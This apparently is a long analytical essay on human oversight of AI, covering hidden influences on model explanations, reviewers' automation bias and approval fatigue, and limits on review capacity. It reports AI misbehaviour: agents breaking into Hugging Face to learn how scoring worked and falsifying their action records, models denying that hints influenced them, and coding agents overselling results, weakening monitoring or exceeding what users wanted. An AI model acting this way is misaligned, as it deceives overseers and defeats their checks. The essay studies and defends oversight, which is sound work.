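It can also miss an influence that the model mentions only to dismiss. Grok 4.1 Fast often referred to applicants' backgrounds, and in loan decisions it called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count such a dismissal as a mention, so if it appeared often enough, they would drop the feature from their list of hidden influences even if it still changed the decisions. That makes sense for a study of omissions, but a reviewer might find the dismissal more reassuring than silence. She should ask how each feature affects the decisions, whether or not the explanation mentions it.

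A tester can also vary details that should affect the decision. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring tools, uses 14 job descriptions and 210 resumes with controlled changes in qualifications to test whether the tools' decisions change. If a tool gives the same verdict after the tester removes a required qualification from a resume, its explanation may cite the candidate's experience without mentioning that the tool ignored the requirement.

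### Asking the model what influenced it

Asking the model would be much easier. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) examined this in 9,154 trials with 11 models. The models answered multiple-choice exam questions with added hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. One hint tagged an option as verified, and another said that a user who was usually correct believed an option was correct.

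| What Mehta did | How often models reported a hint |
|---|---|
| Asked them to think step by step | 20.7% mentioned it |
| Also told them that he was monitoring their reasoning | 21.8% mentioned it |
| Asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint | 99.4% said they had |
| Told them beforehand to look for hints and report them | 100% reported one |
| Gave the same instruction when there was no hint | 68.2% reported one |

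The 20.7% is not comparable with Chen and colleagues' figures because it covers every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint. There is less reason for an explanation to mention a hint that the model ignored.

Mehta's follow-up question cannot establish his conclusion that models see the hints and choose not to report them. The exam question was still in the conversation, so a model could have found the hint by rereading the text after he asked. Mehta acknowledges that the follow-up question may also have made models more likely to answer yes.

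A model can also notice a hint without following it. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered that GDP stands for gross domestic product. When Mehta asked about hints, it replied that it had noticed the tag on another option but had relied on its own knowledge. If models say yes in 99.4% of cases, whether or not the hint changed the answer, a reviewer can infer almost nothing from a yes about the hint's effect.

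Another of Mehta's figures is hard to reconcile with the 99.4%. In 382 trials of the main experiment, models picked the wrong answer that the hint suggested and did not mention the hint. Mehta classes 317 of these as denials in the follow-up and only 65 as admissions. One possible explanation is that the follow-up asked both whether the model had noticed a hint and whether the hint had influenced it, and that many models admitted noticing the hint but denied its influence. If so, they tended to deny the influence in the cases where a reviewer most needs to know about it.

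The instruction to look for hints may also produce false reports. Models reported a hint in 150 of 220 trials that contained none, so a reviewer who demands a list of influences may get some that do not exist. The true rate may be lower because Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint", "notice" and "metadata", and no person checked the results. This method could count "I see no hints here" as a report of a hint. The same weakness affects the 100% figure, which fell to between 85% and 90% when he tried more kinds of hint.

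In another experiment, the instruction seemed to make the models' answers worse. Accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the share of answers that followed the misleading hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Some of this may be because the conditions used different questions. Still, an accountant who tells the expense model to watch out for pressure from senior staff should check that the instruction has not made it more deferential.

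So if the accountant asks the model, "Did the line about the finance director influence you?", she shouldn't rely on a yes or a no. An open question may not help either, since Hao and colleagues mostly got unrelated reasons. She could ask which parts of the email might sway a decision, then rerun the claim several times with each part deleted in turn. A wrong suggestion would only add a few runs. The model's list might still omit the part that mattered, so she should add her own suspicions.

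### When reviewers know about the influence

Even after a test exposes an influence, somebody has to correct for it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers do this in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times in a row. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen added numbers or how much of a loan the applicant repaid.

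About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Both AIs were conventional prediction programs, not language models. The researchers told the people using the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected the grade. Because the influence was disclosed, this should have been an easier case than the loan decision about religion.

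Reviewers did not correct the generic AI's bias. Those who decided without AI favoured women, those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led reviewers to discriminate against Italians. Reviewers were just as likely to follow the generic AI's advice as the fair AI's.

Yet even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. A reviewer who had overruled the AI in five of her 12 choices would have good reason to think she was using her own judgment. The researchers could detect the AI's influence only by comparing hundreds of people who had received different advice.

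Reviewers also had little incentive to overrule the AI, since most would have earned more by following either AI every time than by making their own choices. In later interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. The experiment shows that a warning was not enough when nobody had told reviewers how to respond to it and discriminating could be profitable. It does not show that people are unable to correct a bias they know about.

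In another hiring experiment, people followed an AI much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen resumes with a simulated AI that had racial preferences. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the applicants were equally qualified men, and participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. The trade publication HR Dive reports that when the AI was severely biased, participants followed its suggestions about 90% of the time. Because the applicants were equally qualified, a second reviewer could not have identified any single choice as a mistake.

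Most of the bias remained even among participants who first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious preferences. HR Dive reports that bias fell by 13% in this group.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's work, recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and giving reviewers data on their own decisions. An employer could go further and run a paired test on the reviewer and the AI together. The employer would send the same application under two names to different reviewers, show each of them the AI's advice, and compare their final decisions. Testing the AI alone would not show what bias the reviewers add or how much of the AI's bias they remove.

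### Reconstructing motives after an incident

Sometimes reviewers have records of what a model did but can no longer run it. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

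The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and copies of the messages and files the agents had sent one another. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. At first, OpenAI gave them only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection method can show how agents behaved during an attack but may leave out what led up to it. After METR described the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied a broader one.

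To test whether the broader set was complete, the investigators picked 100 random messages and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many transcripts had small gaps. Reviewers in other fields could copy this check. For example, an accountant could pick random payments from the bank statement and see whether each has a matching record in the expense system.

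There was far too much text for three people to read, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise it, and then checked selected passages themselves.

METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked, although an obvious explanation was that they wanted to steal the answers to the test. The agents' reasoning pointed to this motive, but METR's conclusion does not depend only on their own accounts, because their situation pointed to it too. Many were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. They had also worked out how to produce the expected answers by other means, but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. Stolen answers would therefore have been of little use to them, while details of the scoring could have been very useful.

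The chains of thought may have been more reliable than parts of the action record. The agents looked for ways to falsify that record because they expected the scorer to read it, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. All the false entries METR found were small, obvious tests, though METR could not rule out subtler ones. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to look at it. This is some reason to think they did not write it to mislead a reader, but they may still have left out things that influenced them.

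The investigators could not run a paired test on the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. They could have told some agents that the scorer looked only at the final answer and given others the original instructions. If the first group had ignored Hugging Face, the case that scoring motivated the attack would have been much stronger. Without such a test, METR says only that the attack "seemed" to have this motive.

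METR is less confident in its account than it would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand. The analysis agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one transcript, an agent had attached an innocent-looking description to a malicious change. The summary did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analysis agent suggested that the first may have overstated how worrying it was. METR also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled it, since other copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

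According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation, which could take weeks or months, should also examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The August investigation covered neither question. Transcripts of the agents' actions in July could suggest an answer to the second, but testing that answer would require running the model in those other circumstances.

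## What repeated approval does to reviewers

An accountant who reruns a suspicious claim already has a reason to be careful. On an ordinary day she has no such reason, because she may approve hundreds of claims a week, nearly all of them sound, and nothing distinguishes the few that aren't.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this kind of work in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". When engineers automate most of a job, they leave a person to watch the machine and take over if it fails. Watching is exhausting, and the person no longer gets the daily practice that made her good at the job. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before, because they must still handle rare but critical failures.

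### Bias, inattention and lost skill

Automation bias affects reviewers even when they have contrary evidence in front of them. For example, an accountant who finds no client meeting in the diary might decide that somebody forgot to log it, because the model has been right all month. In one study, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine shut it down. The same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the power to idle.

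A reviewer who has lost vigilance misses contrary evidence because she has stopped looking for it. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that warned them of possible collisions. When it failed near the end, far fewer of them noticed a conflict than when they had handled the traffic by hand. Approval fatigue is a loss of vigilance that comes from answering many requests for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as the point where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

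Reviewers lose skill more slowly. After two years of approving the model's decisions, the accountant might still open every receipt but no longer recognise a forged one.

The log doesn't show which of these caused a wrong approval, but the remedies differ. A break can restore a reviewer's attention but not a lost skill, and a warning about automation bias won't help a reviewer who never opened the diary.

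### One dangerous command among routine ones

Coding agents offer unusually good data on approval fatigue because they ask for permission so often. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many subscribers. In this mode a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky, handles most approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing auto mode with human approval.

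A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one routine permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so approving it did no harm.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

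| | Tester approved | Tester blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 800 | 137 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 110 | 6 | 116 |
| Total | 910 | 143 | 1,053 |

A firm that used both checks and stopped any command either one blocked would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 using the classifier alone. People caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their successes had been unrelated to the classifier's. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, so adding human review helped very little here.

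Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 or more prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

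Fatigue also cannot explain most of the failures. If every tester had done as well as the early ones, they would have blocked about 179 commands, only 36 more than they did. Even fresh testers approved five out of six commands. They may not have read or understood the prompts, or they may not have cared what happened in a test environment that was not their own.

Anthropic was justifying its own product, and its testers had no code of their own at stake. A developer with her own files on the machine would probably take more care. But to match the classifier, she would have to block dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did, and owning the files seems very unlikely to make that much difference.

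A more serious reservation is that the commands were "clearly dangerous". In tests Anthropic reported when it introduced auto mode, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The user knows what she agreed to, so in these cases she has evidence that the classifier lacks.

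Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, though this comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and people who choose auto mode may use Claude for different work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions were flagged. For example, if the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions in every 10,000 would contain serious harm, and auto mode's advantage would disappear.

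Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on. This is consistent with its results, because the experiment measured people clicking through prompts in the middle of another task, which is different from an engineer sitting down to examine one change to a live database.

People did much better in an experiment with shorter sessions and clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 people from outside the software industry to approve or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required. The overreaching action they allowed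 most often was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would mind. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68% of the overreaching actions.

Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. That may have helped, but the high proportion of bad actions may have helped too. Someone with good reason to refuse seven of 18 requests is unlikely to fall into the habit of approving.

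### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for approval before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to take a single action. Users may think about plans but approve commands without thinking, though there are other possible explanations for the difference.

The simplest is that a plan contains more to object to. If a user objects to 3% of individual steps, and her objections are independent of one another, the chance that she objects to something in a plan of *n* steps is

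$$1-0.97^n$$

For 16 steps, this comes to 39%. A user who paid equal attention to every command and plan could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures. Anthropic also acknowledges that most commands are routine, so a low rejection rate is partly what we would expect from careful reviewers.

Rejecting a plan also has a different effect from rejecting a single command once work is under way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that tools distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an entire approach. If an agent plans to build a new database and the developer wants the old one repaired, she can reject the plan. If she refuses only one command during the work, the agent may try another way to build the new database.

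*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, but most approval prompts show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever is in the script, which the prompt does not show. Among 290 incident reports in that study, uninformative prompts contributed to 31. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

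The user can also judge a plan against what she wants done, which she knows independently of the agent. To judge a command, she needs technical knowledge and sometimes has to look at files that are not on the screen. This difference would remain even if she never got tired.

Frequency probably matters too, since users see far fewer plans than commands. The available figures cannot separate these causes, but an experiment could do so by showing some users plain descriptions of each command's effects while keeping the number of prompts the same.

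*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code does not make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions without looking closely more often than those who did not. The survey cannot show why, but it gives little support to the idea that knowing the risk is enough to keep people careful.

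Many users stop answering permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permissions or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Salerno and colleagues warn that a tool should not treat this as a preference and ask even less in future, because people may approve repeatedly out of fatigue.

### When the AI is usually right

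A reviewer can also reduce her effort deliberately, because checking costs more than it seems to be worth. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, sets this out in a mathematical model. Suppose a careful check always reveals the right answer but has a cost *C*, measured on the same scale as the chance of being right. The reviewer then checks a case only if

$$P(\text{AI is wrong})>C$$

Suppose *C* is 0.1 for the accountant. If the expense model is wrong about 20% of claims and she cannot tell which, she checks them all, and no errors get through. If the firm improves the model so that it is wrong about only 5%, she stops checking and 50 errors in every 1,000 claims get through, so the better model leads to worse decisions. With a perfect model, there are again no errors. As the model improves from 20% wrong to perfect, the accuracy of the final decisions therefore falls and then recovers.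 In Dell'Acqua's full version, the strength of the AI's recommendation varies, so she checks some cases and not others.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each decided which of 44 job applicants to interview based on their mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew the applicants' real scores. Some recruiters had no AI. The others received advice from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew which one they had.

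Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85% AI, and clicked through more of the details. They also made somewhat better decisions. The difference was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence, but not on whether the decision was right. Recruiters with either AI did better on average than those with none.

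In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critical reading of the results, Collins (2024) calculates that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with a weaker AI and 74.4% with a better one. But the better AI was right 85% of the time by itself, so a recruiter who let it make every decision would have been more accurate than those who used it as an aid, by more than ten percentage points.

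This is hard to reconcile with Dell'Acqua's explanation that recruiters did worse because they followed the better AI too readily. They must have overruled it in at least a tenth of cases, and they were usually wrong when they did. Perhaps they still overruled the better AI sometimes, but after reading the application more hastily. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would appear again if the experiment were repeated. He also notes that the recruiters read different descriptions of the two AIs, which said the company was "pleased" with one and "very pleased" with the other. He has more confidence in the results on time and effort, which matter most here.

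The experiment suggests that a firm cannot measure what share of this year's model's mistakes its accountant catches and assume she will catch the same share when next year's model makes fewer. The firm still should not give her a worse model just to keep her attentive.

### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Effective oversight needs attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task, which people maintain by doing the work that an agent takes over. Agents also produce plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can follow, so users fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that a program is correct if it passes its tests. The longer they work this way, the less able they are to step in when something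 unusual happens.

Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that the decline could reinforce itself without anyone intending it. Developers often train and evaluate agents using signals of user approval. If a tired reviewer approves anything that reads smoothly, training on her approvals rewards smooth summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely. The disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues on training with human approval offers some support for this concern.

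The evidence that skills decline is suggestive. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues on whether doctors who perform colonoscopies lose skill after exposure to AI. The study covered several medical centres, but it was observational, so something else may have changed over the same period. Salerno and colleagues mention research by Balepur and colleagues in which students with coding agents did better on their initial task but understood the code less well. Those students may never have acquired the skill, which is a different problem from losing it. An experienced accountant could recover a lost skill with practice, but a trainee who has only ever approved the model's decisions would have to learn it for the first time.

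People in both studies used AI to do their own work, but the argument about oversight concerns people who approve an AI's work. A direct test would measure how well accountants find bad claims unaided, then assign some to process claims by hand and others to approve a model's decisions, and repeat the measurement a year later.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already running, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. However, there is some evidence of adaptation. Dell'Acqua's recruiters improved as they worked with the weaker AI. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often,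 but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have stopped reading individual prompts and started watching the work as a whole. That could be a sensible use of limited attention, as long as harm builds up slowly enough for them to stop it.

### What might keep reviewers alert

An obvious remedy is to ask reviewers for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical reviewers of the same coding agent. One receives five requests and reads them all. The other receives hundreds and approves the malicious one out of habit, so the result is worse despite the additional oversight.

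Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of when this holds. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous commands when she sees few prompts and 5% when she sees many, and that a filter passes on a share *s* of the dangerous commands. She then catches 0.17*s* of them with the filter and 0.05 without it, so the filter helps if

$$s>\frac{0.05}{0.17}\approx 0.29$$

Even a filter that hid two-thirds of the dangerous commands from her would slightly increase the number she caught. But the hidden commands would run unreviewed unless something else stopped them, and she would still miss most of the dangerous ones she saw.

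Prompting reviewers less often does not guarantee that they pay closer attention either. In another group in Yan's experiment, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and left the other ten to people, including all seven that went beyond the task. People blocked those seven 53.9% of the time, no better than people who decided on all 18. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed those decisions and so saved them no attention. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions.

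A firm can also limit the damage from a careless approval by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can work without touching anything outside. Anthropic has reported that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%, though somebody has to configure the boundary correctly. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the answers called for agents whose actions were limited, visible or reversible.

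For the decisions that remain, Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding friction at chosen points. The accountant might have to record her own verdict on a large claim before seeing the model's decision, or state the evidence for her approval. They cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which such requirements reduced overreliance on AI. Early evidence also suggests that people like these systems less, and if a firm added friction to every £12 taxi fare, reviewers would soon stop reading those prompts too.

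Breaks, shifts and rotation address fatigue directly. The evidence for them comes largely from older research on sustained attention, including studies of people supervising several unmanned vehicles. In Anthropic's experiment, rest could plausibly have brought tired testers back, at best, to the fresh testers' 17%. Rest therefore helps little unless the prompts also give people something they can judge.

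Practice is meant to keep reviewers from losing their skill. The accountant could process one batch of claims a month without the model, and the firm could then compare her decisions with the model's. This would also give the firm a set of decisions that the model did not influence. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that the person who approves an output should not benefit from approving it. Users of coding agents rarely meet this condition, since they want the task finished and each refusal delays it.

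To find out whether any of this works, a firm has to monitor its reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. This pattern can mislead, because Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent less time on later applications without becoming less accurate. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that firms could also use the data to police staff.

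Planted test cases, or canaries, directly measure how well a reviewer detects errors. If the accountant misses the errors planted among the claims she reviews, she takes a break, changes tasks or gets more training. Airport security similarly uses software that adds images of threats to X-rays of luggage. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies from 2005 and 2025 on how well this measures a screener's performance. Planted cases might also improve performance, since a reviewer who regularly finds errors has a reason to keep looking.

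A handful of planted cases gives only a rough estimate of one person's detection rate. If the accountant catches 8 out of 20, her true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. Anthropic planted only one command per tester, which was enough to measure the group but not any individual in it. The firm must also make sure it doesn't pay the planted claims she approves. The planted claims must resemble the real bad ones, because the firm will learn very little about how she handles a £240 dinner by planting £9,000 ones.

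## When AI produces more than people can check

By planting errors, a firm can learn how often its accountant notices a bad claim among those she looks at. But if a model produces thousands of outputs a day, she may never open most of them. Coverage is the share of all outputs that a reviewer examines at all, and review can stop a fault only if someone examines the output and also recognises what is wrong with it. If *c* is coverage and *d* is the detection rate, then

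$$\text{share of faults stopped}=c\times d,\qquad c=\min\left(1,\ \frac{T}{N\times m}\right)$$

where *T* is the number of minutes that reviewers have, *N* is the number of outputs, and *m* is the number of minutes they spend on each.

Suppose a company's AI agents take 10,000 actions a day, and five reviewers each spend six hours a day checking them. That gives the reviewers 1,800 minutes in total. Checking every action would take 20,000 minutes at two minutes each, so they can check only 9% of the actions. If they detect 13.6% of the faulty actions they examine, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, they stop about 1.2% of all faults.

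The company would need 56 reviewers to cover everything at that speed, and they would still stop only 13.6% of the faults. Alternatively, the five could spend about 11 seconds on each action, but the accountant needs a minute just to look something up in the office diary.

Reviewers with so little time may do better to check fewer outputs more carefully. If they spent four minutes on each action instead of two, their coverage would halve to 4.5%. But if the extra time let them consult something like the diary and detect 80% of the faults they examined, they would stop 3.6% of all faults, three times as many as before. Slower review stops more faults whenever the detection rate grows by a larger factor than the time per action.

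The number of faults that reviewers catch is a poor guide to how many get through. If 1% of the 10,000 actions are faulty, the five reviewers examine about nine of the 100 faults and stop one or two. If the agents then take 20,000 actions a day, the reviewers still examine 900 and stop one or two faults, but the number that get through doubles from about 99 to about 199.

### How much AI systems now produce

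Some companies already have far more than 10,000 actions a day to check. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month. If checking each decision took two minutes and reviewers worked six hours a day for 21 days, Anthropic would have needed about 265,000 reviewers.

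At Anthropic, an automated monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out, and blocks about one in 47,000. Another automated system checks the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person. Anthropic measures its oversight by coverage, latency and the rate at which cases are escalated, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Its 100% coverage figure refers to the automated monitor, and human coverage is close to zero.

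Most people who use agents work at a much smaller scale than this. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that 84% of users ran only one or two agents at a time, and that even those who ran several spent 80% of their time with just one. It suggests that people's attention may reach its limit at about two agents. Some users do mainly manage agents, though, and Anthropic's classification of Claude Code sessions includes orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines as one of nine kinds of work.

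A single agent can also do more between checks. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code's longest runs without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

At high volume, even rare faults become numerous. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling by the agent in 1.8% of one set of coding sessions and 0.1% of another. In 10,000 sessions, that is 180 cases at the higher rate and 10 at the lower. The first set also had severe cases of an agent weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission, in 1.9% of sessions. The two sets differ so much that a firm would be unwise to assume either set's rates apply to its own agents.

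Few organisations publish data on whether their checking keeps up with what AI produces. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for this in AI research, where automated work could outpace people's ability to oversee it.

### What happened when a company doubled its output

The best measurements come from software development. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other developers can inspect before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

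The company reached its target in the tenth month. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many pull requests. The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61. If longer changes take longer to read, each reviewer's workload more than doubled.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person commented fell from about 39% to about 21%. Combined with the growth in volume, these shares give a rough estimate of how many pull requests people reviewed and commented on.

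| | For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | The corresponding 310 in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person wrote a comment on it | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore reviewing more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The company relied on automated review, whose coverage rose from about 19% to about 84%.

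Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout the period, while silent approvals roughly doubled. If people had kept reading as closely as before, and the code had stayed about as good, they would probably have found more to comment on as the number of reviews grew. A silent approval may still come from someone who read the change carefully and found nothing wrong, and the automated reviewers may have raised points that people would otherwise have made.

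Reviewers do not seem to have been especially lax with AI-written code. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. He and colleagues compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. People were about equally likely to review both kinds, but the AI-authored ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge.

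The average load per reviewer can hide a heavier burden on the people who know the code best. He and colleagues say the extra output concentrates maintenance on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. As evidence, they cite a study by Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) of open-source projects after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot arrived.

### Why stable merge and revert rates are weak reassurance

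The company's usual quality figures barely changed. The merge rate, the share of pull requests that developers accept into the product, fell from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests.

He and colleagues put little weight on the merge rate because it depends on the reviewers. Reviewers who approve everything without reading it produce a high merge rate, and so do careful reviewers whose colleagues write good code. Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge. If lenient reviewers had let more bad code through, developers should have had to revert more of it.

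But the revert rate can fall even as the number of reverts rises, if the volume of changes grows faster. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes and reverts 20 of them, a rate of 2%. If it later merges 3,100 and reverts 50, the rate has fallen to 1.6%, although the number of reverts has more than doubled. Something similar happened here. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold. Somebody also has to notice a fault before reverting it, and a third of the new changes had no human reader.

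He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but their data do not rule out hidden defects or code that will be expensive to maintain. The company was unusually keen on AI and gave its developers unlimited use of the tools, so the researchers regard the gain in output as an upper bound for the industry.

### When the extra work does not reach users

That company avoided a backlog by having people check a smaller share of its output. Other developers may have let work pile up before it reached users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Adopting the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, multiplied lines of code by 17.3, commits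 (recorded sets of changes) by 2.8 and pull requests by 2.5. It multiplied releases, the packaged versions that people can install, by only 1.3.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage, *X*, with human effort, *H*. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both inputs have equal weight (an assumption made here to keep the example simple), the output of a stage is

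$$Y=\left(\frac{X^{-3}+H^{-3}}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

When *X* and *H* are both 1, output is 1. If AI raises *X* to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises to only 1.24, and even unlimited code would not raise it above 1.26. At *X* = 2.8, 10% more code raises output by less than 0.5%, while 10% more human effort raises it by more than 9%. A firm in this position would gain far more from hiring reviewers than from running more agents.

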